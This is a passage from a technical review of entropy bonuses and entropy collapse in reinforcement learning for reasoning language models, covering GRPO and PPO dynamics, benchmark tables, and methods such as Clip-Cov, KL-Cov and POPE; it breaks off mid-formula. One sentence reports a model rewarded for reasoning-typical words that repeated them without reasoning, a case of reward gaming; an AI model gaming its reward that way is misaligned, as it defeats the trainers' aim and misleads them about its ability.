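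The entropy gradient doesn't account for reward lost later in the response, so it raises the probability of a token that will derail the answer just as much as that of an equally improbable token that won't. This alone isn't enough to cause an explosion, because the reward term should supply the missing information. However, that term gets direct evidence about a token only when a rollout contains it, while the bonus acts on the whole vocabulary at every position. By step 40, the model had written 40,960 rollouts. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, 0.1% of them noise, they contained about 41,000 noise tokens, fewer than one for every three tokens in a tail of 150,000. The network would have to learn to suppress most of the tail by generalising from the noise tokens it had sampled.

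The gradient of the ordinary bonus also omits each token's effect on later entropy, and this omission probably slows inflation. An odd token makes the following positions more uncertain, so a bonus that credited the token for their entropy would encourage odd tokens even more.

### When every rollout fails

The reward's push disappears completely when every rollout in a group fails. *DRIFT* (2026) derives how often a group of $G$ independent rollouts has identical rewards, if each has a probability $p$ of being correct:

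$$P_{\text{equal}}=(1-p)^G+p^G.$$

With eight rollouts and $p=0.5$, under 1% of groups are like this. With $p=0.05$ it is 66%, nearly all of them complete failures.

Noise makes complete failures more common, so it could remove the signal that would otherwise suppress the noise. Suppose a policy chooses between two sensible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, gets half of its noise-free responses right, and any noise token makes the answer wrong. The table gives the result for groups of eight.

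| Probability in the tail | Entropy (nats) | Chance of a correct answer | Groups with a reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 18% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 0.73 | 6.8% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.33% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The reward signal is almost gone by the time entropy has risen by 0.1 nats. A real model would lose it more slowly, because it can recover from some noise tokens and finish many responses in far fewer than 1,000 tokens. But it would still lose the signal long before its policy became uniform, and the entropy bonus could then keep raising entropy without a reward signal to counteract it.

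Groups in which every rollout succeeds also have no reward gradient, but they don't create the same trap. If noise makes one of eight correct rollouts fail, the rewards differ again, and Dr. GRPO gives the failed rollout an advantage of about −0.88. In a group where every rollout already fails, more noise leaves every reward at 0.

PPO doesn't compute advantages within groups, but it can have a similar problem. Its value network learns to predict the reward, so if every response fails, the prediction and the advantages both approach 0. The 64-point loss on Countdown happened under PPO, so a severe failure doesn't require computing advantages within groups.

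*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) measured the share of groups with identical rewards while training agents to operate phone apps with GRPO. Such groups persisted throughout training, and their share tended to increase. The KL penalty was the only term left in the objective for these groups. Jiang and colleagues' run had no KL penalty, so only the entropy bonus would have remained. The claim that an entropy bonus dominates the update in all-fail groups is still a deduction from the objective. Testing it would require logging the share of all-fail groups in a run while its entropy explodes.

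### The same coefficient can have opposite effects

*Magistral* (2025) compared two training datasets on a 3B model, using the same bonus coefficient for both. Entropy fell when the data was only mathematics and exploded when it also included code. No single threshold for $\lambda$ therefore applies to every dataset, though the comparison doesn't isolate which feature of the data was responsible.

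The balance can also change during a run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning after pre-training, argues that a constant bonus can't hold entropy steady because the reward's tendency to reduce entropy varies over training. A coefficient that balances this tendency at one step may be too small or too large a few hundred steps later.

Jiang and colleagues saw entropy explode at a much smaller coefficient while testing SIREN, their method for limiting the bonus to plausible tokens at the most uncertain positions. Without the component that holds entropy near its starting level, entropy rose far too high even at $\lambda=0.0001$, where the bonus is worth at most about 0.001 per response. Average accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 46.1% for the complete method. The maximum value of a bonus is therefore a poor guide to whether it will destabilise training,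 and excluding tail tokens from the calculation doesn't by itself prevent entropy from rising too far.

### Which words gain probability

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines individual words, whereas the evidence so far concerns entropy and accuracy. It compares plain GRPO with GRPO plus an entropy bonus of $\lambda=0.002$ when training on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

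They chose two groups of five tokens. The first contained words that can start a new line of reasoning: "but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however". The second contained tokens that are irrelevant to most mathematical reasoning: "cost", "fine", "balanced", "ere" and "trans". Whenever the model sampled one of these tokens, they recorded its probability.

Under plain GRPO, the model gradually stopped sampling the exploratory words at low probability. It still used them, but mostly where it was already confident that they came next. This is a loss because a word like "wait" is useful for exploration when the model could easily have continued without it. The entropy bonus did little to reverse this loss, but it increased low-probability sampling for nearly every token in the second group, the irrelevant tokens.

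The bonus changed where "wait" appeared. At step 256 of training Qwen3-14B-Base, the model sampled some exploratory words at positions with an entropy above 10 nats. This corresponds to more than 22,000 equally likely options, so a "wait" at such a position is close to a random draw from the vocabulary and doesn't indicate a reason to reconsider.

A general flattening of the logits would produce this pattern, because it raises the odds of the rarest tokens by the largest factor. For example, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 multiplies a token's odds relative to the top token by about 5 if those odds were 1 in 100, and by about 460 if they were 1 in 100 million. Once the entropy at a position exceeds 4.6 nats, the bonus also lowers the logit of a word with a probability of 1%, because that word is less surprising than average. Both effects follow from the formulas, but Huang,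 Xu and colleagues did not test whether these effects caused the changes in word use.

Accuracy collapsed sooner with the bonus than with plain GRPO. The table lists the best average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, for runs that made one update per batch of rollouts.

| Model | Plain GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 57.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 48.6% | 23.3% |

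The larger model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 28.5% to 3.8%. These runs used a single bonus coefficient, so a smaller one might have done less harm, as it did for Jiang and colleagues.

The word counts don't prove that the irrelevant tokens caused the collapse, because a failing policy would also produce more of them. More direct evidence comes from an experiment with Lp-Reg, a method by Huang, Xu and colleagues for protecting useful low-probability tokens. The method normally excludes the least probable tokens as presumed noise. Without this filter, entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed.

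They also found that, throughout plain GRPO training, useful exploratory words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones. They compared only tokens that were among the 64 most likely at each position and had a probability below 10%. An entropy bonus over the whole vocabulary does not use this difference.

### Agents that act over many turns

When an agent works through a task over many turns, each turn's output becomes part of the context for the next, so mistakes carry forward and a chain reaction has more turns in which to develop. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in two text simulations, ScienceWorld for scientific experiments and ALFWorld for household tasks. A task can take more than 30 turns, and the agent receives a reward only at the end.

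Xu and colleagues report that under standard PPO, entropy oscillated while the reward stagnated. They attribute this to errors that build up across turns without any intermediate reward to correct them. They don't describe a steady rise that ends in gibberish. The environment's replies may limit how far the inflation spreads by adding coherent text between the agent's turns, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

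Agents trained with an ordinary entropy bonus didn't collapse either. On ScienceWorld, the agent with this bonus earned almost no reward until step 40 and levelled off at a success rate of 50–60%. Plain PPO averaged 38.4% on familiar types of task, so the bonus may have helped. When Xu and colleagues added a penalty for token entropies outside a band around the historical average, the agent was learning by step 20 and reached 80–100%. This suggests instability was holding the agent back, although the penalty acts on entropy that is too low as well as too high.

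They also tried giving early turns a larger bonus than late ones, and found that it worked less well than a uniform bonus. They argue that the turns can't be controlled separately because they share parameters, but their descriptions of the evidence conflict. They describe the entropy curves for late turns as nearly identical under the two schemes in one passage, but in another they say that late-turn entropy falls too fast when the bonus decreases.

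Their theoretical argument is that deviations in entropy can accumulate quadratically. Suppose each turn moves entropy a further $\delta$ away from its target, always in the same direction. After $T$ turns, the deviations sum to

$$\delta+2\delta+\dots+T\delta=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\delta.$$

For ten turns this is $55\delta$, compared with $10\delta$ if the deviation stays at $\delta$ throughout. The result follows from assuming that the drifts never cancel, and Xu and colleagues present it as a worst case. The growth also can't continue indefinitely, because token entropy is bounded. The drift can go in either direction, and their example is a steady fall in entropy.

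## Whether higher entropy means more exploration

An entropy bonus is meant to encourage exploration, which in training means reaching rewarded behaviour that the policy had not reached before. Entropy is only a proxy for exploration and is sometimes a poor one.

Suppose a model can solve a problem only if it begins with an unusual step, which it takes with a probability of 0.01%, and the rest of the solution is routine. Raising that probability to 1% makes a correct answer 100 times as likely. This changes the distribution at only one position, so in a 1,000-token response the average token entropy rises by just 0.000055 nats. Now suppose that 0.1% of the probability at every position moves to tail tokens instead. The average entropy rises by about 0.02 nats, roughly 360 times as much, but if any tail token ruins the answer, a correct answer becomes 63% less likely.

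### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can fail. Two of them, the extremal and causal forms, apply to the entropy bonus.

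The extremal form of Goodhart's law occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which people observed its connection with the goal. In ordinary reasoning text, a high-entropy position often has several sensible next tokens. But if a position has only twenty sensible next tokens, a policy with entropy above 3.0 nats there must put some probability on other tokens.

The causal form occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A model that has learned two ways to solve a problem may give both substantial probability, so entropy is high at the position where they diverge. Raising the entropy directly doesn't teach the model a second method. After "3 × 4 =", for example, flattening the distribution mostly shifts probability to wrong answers. This form can make a bonus useless even at moderate entropy, while the extremal form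 explains why a strong bonus eventually makes the model produce gibberish.

Gradient ascent on the bonus is enough to produce entropy inflation, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form involves another agent that manipulates the proxy for its own ends. The entropy gradient depends only on the current probabilities, so a plain table of logits would get the same gradient as a neural network's outputs. The model doesn't need a goal, knowledge of the bonus or a tendency to scheme against its training. To exploit a flaw in an ordinary reward, a policy must first sample the behaviour that earns it. With the entropy bonus, the trainer differentiates the entropy formula directly, so tail tokens can gain probability before any rollout contains them.

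Proxies more specific than entropy can fail too. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) describes an earlier attempt to reward a model for using words typical of reasoning, which led the model to repeat those words without reasoning.

### The noisy television

Researchers had already met a similar problem with curiosity-driven agents. These agents get extra reward when they predict their next observation badly, which encourages them to visit places they haven't yet learned to predict. But an agent can also keep collecting this reward by watching a television that shows random pictures, because the pictures stay unpredictable however long it watches. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. With the television there, the agent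 learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although it sometimes succeeded after long training.

The television and the vocabulary's tail are both endless sources of unpredictability unrelated to the task. The problem is worse for a language model because the tail is available at every position, whereas a curious agent has to find the television first. A noise token also becomes part of the text that the model has to continue, while watching television doesn't change the maze.

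### Problems the model almost never solves

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether entropy produces exploration. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts before training, each with a budget of about 32,000 tokens.

These problems were very hard for the model, but not all were impossible. A problem that it solves once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of passing the filter. In a later measurement, the original model succeeded in 0.57% of attempts on the set. At that rate, at least 95% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so they produce no reward gradient.

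Qu and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per rollout. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of eight attempts was correct. Plain training, with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty, eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems. They then tried two ways of encouraging exploration:

- **An entropy bonus with a KL penalty.** Entropy exploded early in training and the model never recovered. The share of solvable problems stayed close to that of plain training throughout.
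- **A looser upper clip, without a bonus.** This was meant to let the policy learn more from rare correct rollouts. Entropy rose here too, because the updates took probability from the model's usual tokens without fully teaching it the new solution. The share of solvable problems was no better than with the bonus.

If higher entropy were the same as more exploration, both runs should have solved many more problems than plain training. The result is strong evidence that high entropy isn't sufficient for exploration. However, the experiment covers only one model and one kind of task, and Qu and colleagues report that the outcome was very sensitive to the upper clipping limit. They don't discuss how the outcome depends on the size of the bonus, so a weaker bonus might still help.

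They also tried to optimise pass@k directly, but this did not help, and larger values of $k$ gave worse results. When every rollout in a group fails, the pass@k gradient is zero, just like the ordinary reward gradient. When one rollout succeeds, the method also gives credit to the failures to preserve variety. With eight rollouts, one success and $k=4$, their formula gives each failed rollout 43% of the credit the successful one receives, which weakens the signal from an already rare success.

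Their own method, POPE, adds the beginning of a reference solution to a hard problem and instructs the model to continue from there. For each problem, they tried several lengths and chose the shortest beginning from which the original model succeeded at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The table shows the results on the hard problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt.

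| Training | Single-attempt accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems with and without help | 15.5% | 42.5% |

When Qu and colleagues trained with partial solutions, entropy stayed roughly stable or fell slightly, as it did in comparison runs that mixed in easier problems. So the number of solvable problems rose without an increase in entropy, while in other runs entropy exploded with little effect on that number.

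### High entropy at useful tokens

There is also evidence that entropy accompanies useful reasoning. Cheng and colleagues examined responses by Qwen2.5-7B to mathematics questions and found higher average entropy in three kinds of text:

- **Pivotal tokens**, which connect or direct the steps of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however".
- **Reflective sentences**, in which the model checks its work. They identified these by searching for keywords such as "verify" and "check".
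- **Rare behaviours**, which they defined as sentences from the trained model that differed most from anything the original model wrote. They converted each sentence into a vector, measured its average distance from its five nearest neighbours among the original model's sentences, and took the top 10%.

A second model showed the same pattern on programming tasks. The first two findings support the idea that models are often uncertain at points where a response could go in different directions. The third is harder to interpret, because a meaningless sentence could also be far from anything the original model wrote. All three are correlations, so they don't show that raising entropy would produce more of this behaviour.

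Cheng and colleagues' training method adds to the advantage of tokens sampled at high-entropy positions. The addition is at most half the size of the original advantage, so it can't reverse the direction of an update. The method isn't meant to raise entropy, and because the trainer treats the addition as a constant, no gradient directly increases entropy. When a rollout succeeds, the method reinforces the tokens chosen at high-entropy positions more strongly, which tends to make the policy more certain there.

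After 2,000 steps, average entropy was 0.17 nats with this method and 0.34 with plain GRPO. A third run, with an ordinary entropy bonus, had higher entropy, which spiked after step 1,500. The table gives pass@k for the original model and the three trained versions.

| Benchmark | $k$ | Original model | Plain GRPO | Entropy bonus | Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
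| AIME 2024 | 256 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 128 | 90.4% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MATH500 | 16 | 88.8% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 74.0% |

Among the trained models, the one with the lowest entropy had the best or joint best result on every benchmark. Some of the differences are small, since each AIME set has 30 problems and the gain on AIME 2025 is one extra problem. The original model still beat all three trained versions on AIME 2024 and MATH500, so there the method reduced a loss of variety but did not extend what the model could already solve.

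The ordinary bonus beat plain GRPO on two of the four benchmarks, tied on one and lost slightly on the other. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports a better result for an entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient, which improved both single-answer accuracy and pass@k on mathematics benchmarks. A bonus can therefore help when its strength is controlled during training.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that entropy maintained through clipping reflects genuine exploration. Across 15 combinations of clipping limits, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. This is good evidence against degenerate inflation in those runs, since noise would probably have lowered both scores. But the test used GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics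 problems, so it is weak evidence about problems that the model almost never solves.

### Better optimisation without more exploration

An entropy bonus can also improve results without helping the policy find anything new. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested this in a five-by-five grid in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018). The agent started in one corner and could reach a larger reward in a second corner or a smaller one in a third. They calculated the exact gradient from the rules of the grid, so the agent didn't have to sample a reward to learn from it.

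With the exact gradient and no entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward. With a bonus that shrank during training, none did. The exact gradient already accounted for every path, so the bonus can't have helped by discovering the better reward. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the improvement to the optimisation landscape, i.e. how the objective varies with the parameters. Without the bonus, the poor solution lay in a nearly flat region, separated from the good one by a valley of worse policies. With the bonus, moving away from the poor solution in many directions increased the objective.

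The softmax helps explain the flat region because it scales the reward gradient for each action's logit by that action's probability, even when the gradient is computed exactly. A bonus that restores some probability to a neglected action also restores the gradient for that action.

Ahmed and colleagues then experimented with simulated robots, setting the randomness of the policy directly. In two tasks, Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of the least random policy. The best learning rate was also ten times higher for the most random policy than for the least random. In a third task, HalfCheetah, all the policies reached similar final rewards. Each curve averaged only five runs, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that they can't draw fine distinctions from them. Still, the contrast between tasks suggests that the benefit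 depends heavily on the environment.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The grid had four actions, so entropy could not exceed 1.39 nats. The exact gradient also included the reward lost through every bad action, whereas language model training estimates the gradient from rollouts, which sample only some of the unlikely tokens that a bonus makes more probable.

### What could reconcile the results

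The researchers use "exploration" to mean different things. Cheng and colleagues mostly mean trying and checking ideas within one response. In one of their examples, the task is to find a list of positive integers that sums to 30 and meets two other conditions. The model trained with plain GRPO settles on a list that sums to 35. The model trained with their method tries lists of different lengths and finds the right answer. A policy with zero entropy could write the second response, because the search takes place in the text and doesn't require random choices.

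This may also explain an apparent conflict with Huang, Xu and colleagues, who saw it as a problem that plain GRPO used words like "however" only where the model was already confident. Under Cheng and colleagues' method, pivotal words became more frequent while the entropy at those positions fell, and pass@k mostly improved. Low-probability alternatives matter for finding new strategies during training, but once a model has learned when to check its work, it can do so reliably with little randomness.

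Entropy also moved in opposite directions in the two studies. In Park and colleagues' training with real rewards, it fell even when they removed the upper clipping limit. Higher entropy there meant a smaller fall from the original model's entropy, so the policy was probably keeping alternatives it had learned before reinforcement learning. In Qu and colleagues' runs, entropy rose until it exploded. The extra probability had to go to tokens that were unlikely under the original model, and most of those are useless.

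Problem difficulty probably also matters. When a model solves a problem some of the time, the reward can favour useful alternatives over noise. The model rarely solved Qu and colleagues' problems, so the reward had few successes to reinforce. This could explain why weaker upper clipping preserved useful variety in one study and led to an entropy explosion in the other, although the studies also used different models, response lengths and clipping limits.

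On this reading, entropy can indicate that training has preserved a model's existing alternatives, but raising it is an unreliable way to create new ones. A direct test would train copies of one model to the same average entropy by different methods, on both moderately hard and nearly unsolvable problems. It would then count the problems that each copy solves but the original doesn't. The original model would need a fresh set of attempts as a control, because a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 32 new attempts, even without further training.

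## Entropy collapse, the opposite failure

Raising entropy is an unreliable way to explore, but reward training usually drives entropy towards zero when nothing counteracts it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models for 2,400 gradient steps without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came within the first 200 steps. By step 800 the shares were 94% and 93%, so the remaining two thirds of training improved accuracy only slightly.

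After such a collapse, the rollouts for a prompt are nearly identical and tend to earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Training can also lose good alternatives as entropy falls. Suppose a policy begins its solutions with an unusual but reliable first step 10% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, there is a 43% chance that none uses that step, and training on such a group can only reinforce other first steps. If the step's probability falls to 1%, that chance rises to 92%.

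### Why rewards lower entropy

A training step changes the logit of each token $v$ by some amount $\Delta z_v$. To first order, the change in entropy is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the entropy gradient from earlier, $-\pi_v(\log\pi_v+\mathcal{H})$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\sum_v\pi_v(\log\pi_v+\mathcal{H})\,\Delta z_v=-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}(\log\pi_v,\ \Delta z_v).$$

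The average of $\log\pi_v$ under the policy is $-\mathcal{H}$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability is above the average, and the sum is a covariance. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already probable and lowers those of improbable ones.

Under a plain policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the average logit change is $\eta\,\pi_v A_v$, where $A_v$ is the advantage of token $v$. Cui and colleagues' rule follows:

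$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}(\log\pi_v,\ \pi_v A_v).$$

A policy that chooses among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80 nats. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If the common token A earns the reward, the expected reward is 0.7, so A has an advantage of +0.3 and the others −0.7. If the rare token C earns it, the expected reward is 0.1, so C has an advantage of +0.9 and the others −0.1. The table shows one step with $\eta=1$.

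| | Probability | A rewarded | C rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change for A | 70% | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Logit change for B | 20% | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Logit change for C | 10% | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Entropy change, by the rule | | −0.099 | +0.032 |
| Entropy change, exact | | −0.102 | +0.032 |

Rewarding the common token, A, lowers entropy about three times as much overall as rewarding the rare token, C, raises it. Luo and colleagues derive the effect of a single sampled token, which explains the difference. With an advantage of 1, one sample of A lowers entropy by 0.14 nats and one sample of C raises it by 0.32, but the policy samples A seven times as often. Negative advantages reverse the signs, so punishing a common token raises entropy and punishing a rare one lowers it.

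These effects provably cancel on average if every sampled token has the same advantage. So, to first order, entropy falls only because more probable tokens also tend to receive more reward. This is normal for a competent model, whose more probable answers are right more often than its unusual ones.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the net fall in entropy is the small difference between large opposing effects. Under their assumptions, giving slightly more weight to the rare tokens in successful rollouts can reverse the fall, and longer responses need less extra weight. They also describe a feedback loop in which lower entropy makes rare tokens rarer in the next batch, which weakens the effect that would raise entropy again. The loop can also run in reverse. This near-balance may help explain why small changes in a bonus coefficient can turn collapse into inflation, though their analysis concerns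 reweighted advantages, not entropy bonuses.

Cui and colleagues checked their rule on a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B. They treated each response as a single action and computed the covariance within each group of rollouts. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, as expected if the model's most probable answers are more often correct on easy prompts. They call the match exact in their abstract, but they compared only the shapes of the two curves.

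The rule assumes that every logit can move independently. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for real networks, in which reinforcing one token also moves the logits of other tokens whose gradients overlap with its own. They point out that entropy can collapse even if the trainer samples new rollouts for every update, because it falls when the model's preferences already match the reward. Reusing old rollouts amplifies the effect.

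Much of the useful learning comes from updates that also lower entropy. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, sorted token updates by whether the first-order formula predicts a rise or a fall in entropy, then trained on only one kind at a time. Training on only the entropy-raising updates maintained entropy but hurt the reward. Training on only the entropy-lowering updates improved the reward early, but entropy fell quickly and exploration later declined.

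### Does accuracy have a ceiling?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the relation between entropy and accuracy over a run:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $\mathcal{H}$ is the average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Since $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the effective number of equally likely options per token, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls towards 1. It can't fall below 1, so the formula predicts a ceiling of $b-a$. If $a$ were 30 percentage points, a policy at 0.5 nats could still gain about 19 points before reaching the ceiling, and a policy at 0.05 nats only 1.5.

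The 11 models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Five were from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Mistral, two from Llama and one from DeepSeek. The tasks were mathematics and programming. Most of the fitted runs used GRPO, but RLOO and PRIME, two algorithms that estimate advantages differently, gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

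A good fit doesn't prove that a policy has to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change fast at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two free constants might fit them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other groups saw different patterns with other models or with rollouts from another policy, and don't claim the law is universal.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by preventing entropy from collapsing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37 nats. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, to 34.0%. Plain GRPO reached 31.4%, and its entropy fell to 0.018 nats. The ceiling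 therefore applies to unregulated training, not to reinforcement learning in general. However, the benefit was small. The gain on AIME was less than one problem out of 30, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and accuracy on a programming benchmark was 6.3%, compared with 12.4% for plain GRPO.

### What speeds up the collapse

Jin and colleagues identified three influences on entropy. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers among 64 attempts per problem. Rows use the full training set unless they mention 616 problems.

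| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, 1 update, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| Successful rollouts only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Failed rollouts only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
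| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |

Raising the upper clipping limit on the importance ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented entropy collapse and raised entropy. Reducing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because training could then suppress rare tokens further. Increasing the lower limit to 0.88 made the collapse milder.

More updates on the same batch of rollouts made entropy fall faster under the standard limits and rise faster with the looser upper limit.

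To test how the variety of training problems affects entropy, Jin and colleagues grouped the problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity and trained on only the largest clusters. Entropy generally fell further with fewer problems, and usually further with clustered problems than with the same number of random ones. They emphasise that training on 616 problems gave an average accuracy comparable to the full dataset. However, pass@64 was almost 5 points lower, so the model could solve fewer problems within 64 attempts.

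They attribute the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Training only on successful rollouts produced the lowest entropy in the table, and training only on failed ones produced the highest. They argue that a positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token, which is usually already probable, and lowers the probability of all others. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's probability and raises the others'.

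This can't be the full explanation. Changing a prompt's baseline doesn't change the direction of its average update. Keeping only the successes amounts to a baseline of 0, and keeping only the failures amounts to a baseline of 1. With large groups and fresh rollouts, both would push the policy in the same direction on any given prompt, although they would weight prompts differently. The difference in the experiment must therefore come from something else, such as small groups, clipping or several updates per batch.

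Whatever the cause, adjusting the weight on successful rollouts is an effective way to control entropy. In one version of Jin and colleagues' method, the trainer reduces this weight when entropy is below 0.2 nats and increases it otherwise. This kept entropy near the target and gave an average accuracy of 45.7%, the highest of the methods they compared, though only 0.7 points above GRPO with four updates.

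### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

An ordinary entropy bonus can also stop the collapse, but its coefficient is hard to set. In Cui and colleagues' tests, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. The same value caused the explosion in Jiang and colleagues' run.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few updates that lower entropy most. Both of their methods begin by giving each sampled token $i$ in the batch a score:

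$$c_i=\big(\log\pi_i-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over all sampled tokens in the batch. The average of these scores is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The two methods treat high-scoring tokens differently:

- **Clip-Cov** takes the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random and removes them from the gradient. The number it removes is 0.02% of the batch, or 200 tokens in a million.
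- **KL-Cov** ranks all tokens by score and takes the top 0.2% for the 7B model or 0.02% for the 32B model. These tokens stay in the gradient, but each one carries a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the rollouts, not from the reference model.

Both methods mainly protect rare tokens in failed rollouts from suppression, because those tokens get the highest scores, although the rule suggests that the methods hold back common tokens in successful rollouts. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so if the batch average is −0.5, even a token with probability 1 is only 0.5 above average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is about 2.65, so a token in a successful rollout can score at most about 1.3 (0.5 × 2.65). A token with a probability of 0.2% in a failed rollout with an advantage of −1 scores about 5.7. Protecting these rare tokens keeps entropy up, but it may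 preserve noise along with useful alternatives.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the plain mean of the seven scores, which differs by up to 1.3 points from the averages they report.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with a looser upper clip | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

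The larger model gained most, with KL-Cov raising its score from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. Entropy in the KL-Cov runs stayed more than ten times as high as its plateau under plain GRPO. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and accuracy, and they leave open whether an optimal level exists.

Jin and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B were less favourable. Clip-Cov only matched the average accuracy of GRPO with four updates, and KL-Cov fell 1.5 points short, although both had higher pass@64. Selecting tokens by covariance added almost nothing to average accuracy, since removing a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages gave 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov. However, Clip-Cov's pass@64 was 2.7 points higher than with random removal.

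### Overconfidence and vanishing gradients

Collapse also makes a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses higher probability. After GRPO, both kinds had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which rewards certainty, worsened this effect, while positive bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it. The 0.002 bonus also made entropy climb continuously late in training, so better calibration came with a risk of inflation.

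This suggests that collapse partly weakens its own cause. Entropy falls because the model's most probable answers tend to be right, and as it falls, probability becomes a weaker sign of correctness. That would fit Cui and colleagues' observation that the covariance shrinks during training but stays positive.

Low entropy also limits how much the policy can still learn. Shen's first proposition bounds the size of the reward gradient:

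$$\|\nabla V(\pi_\theta)\|\le2\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta),$$

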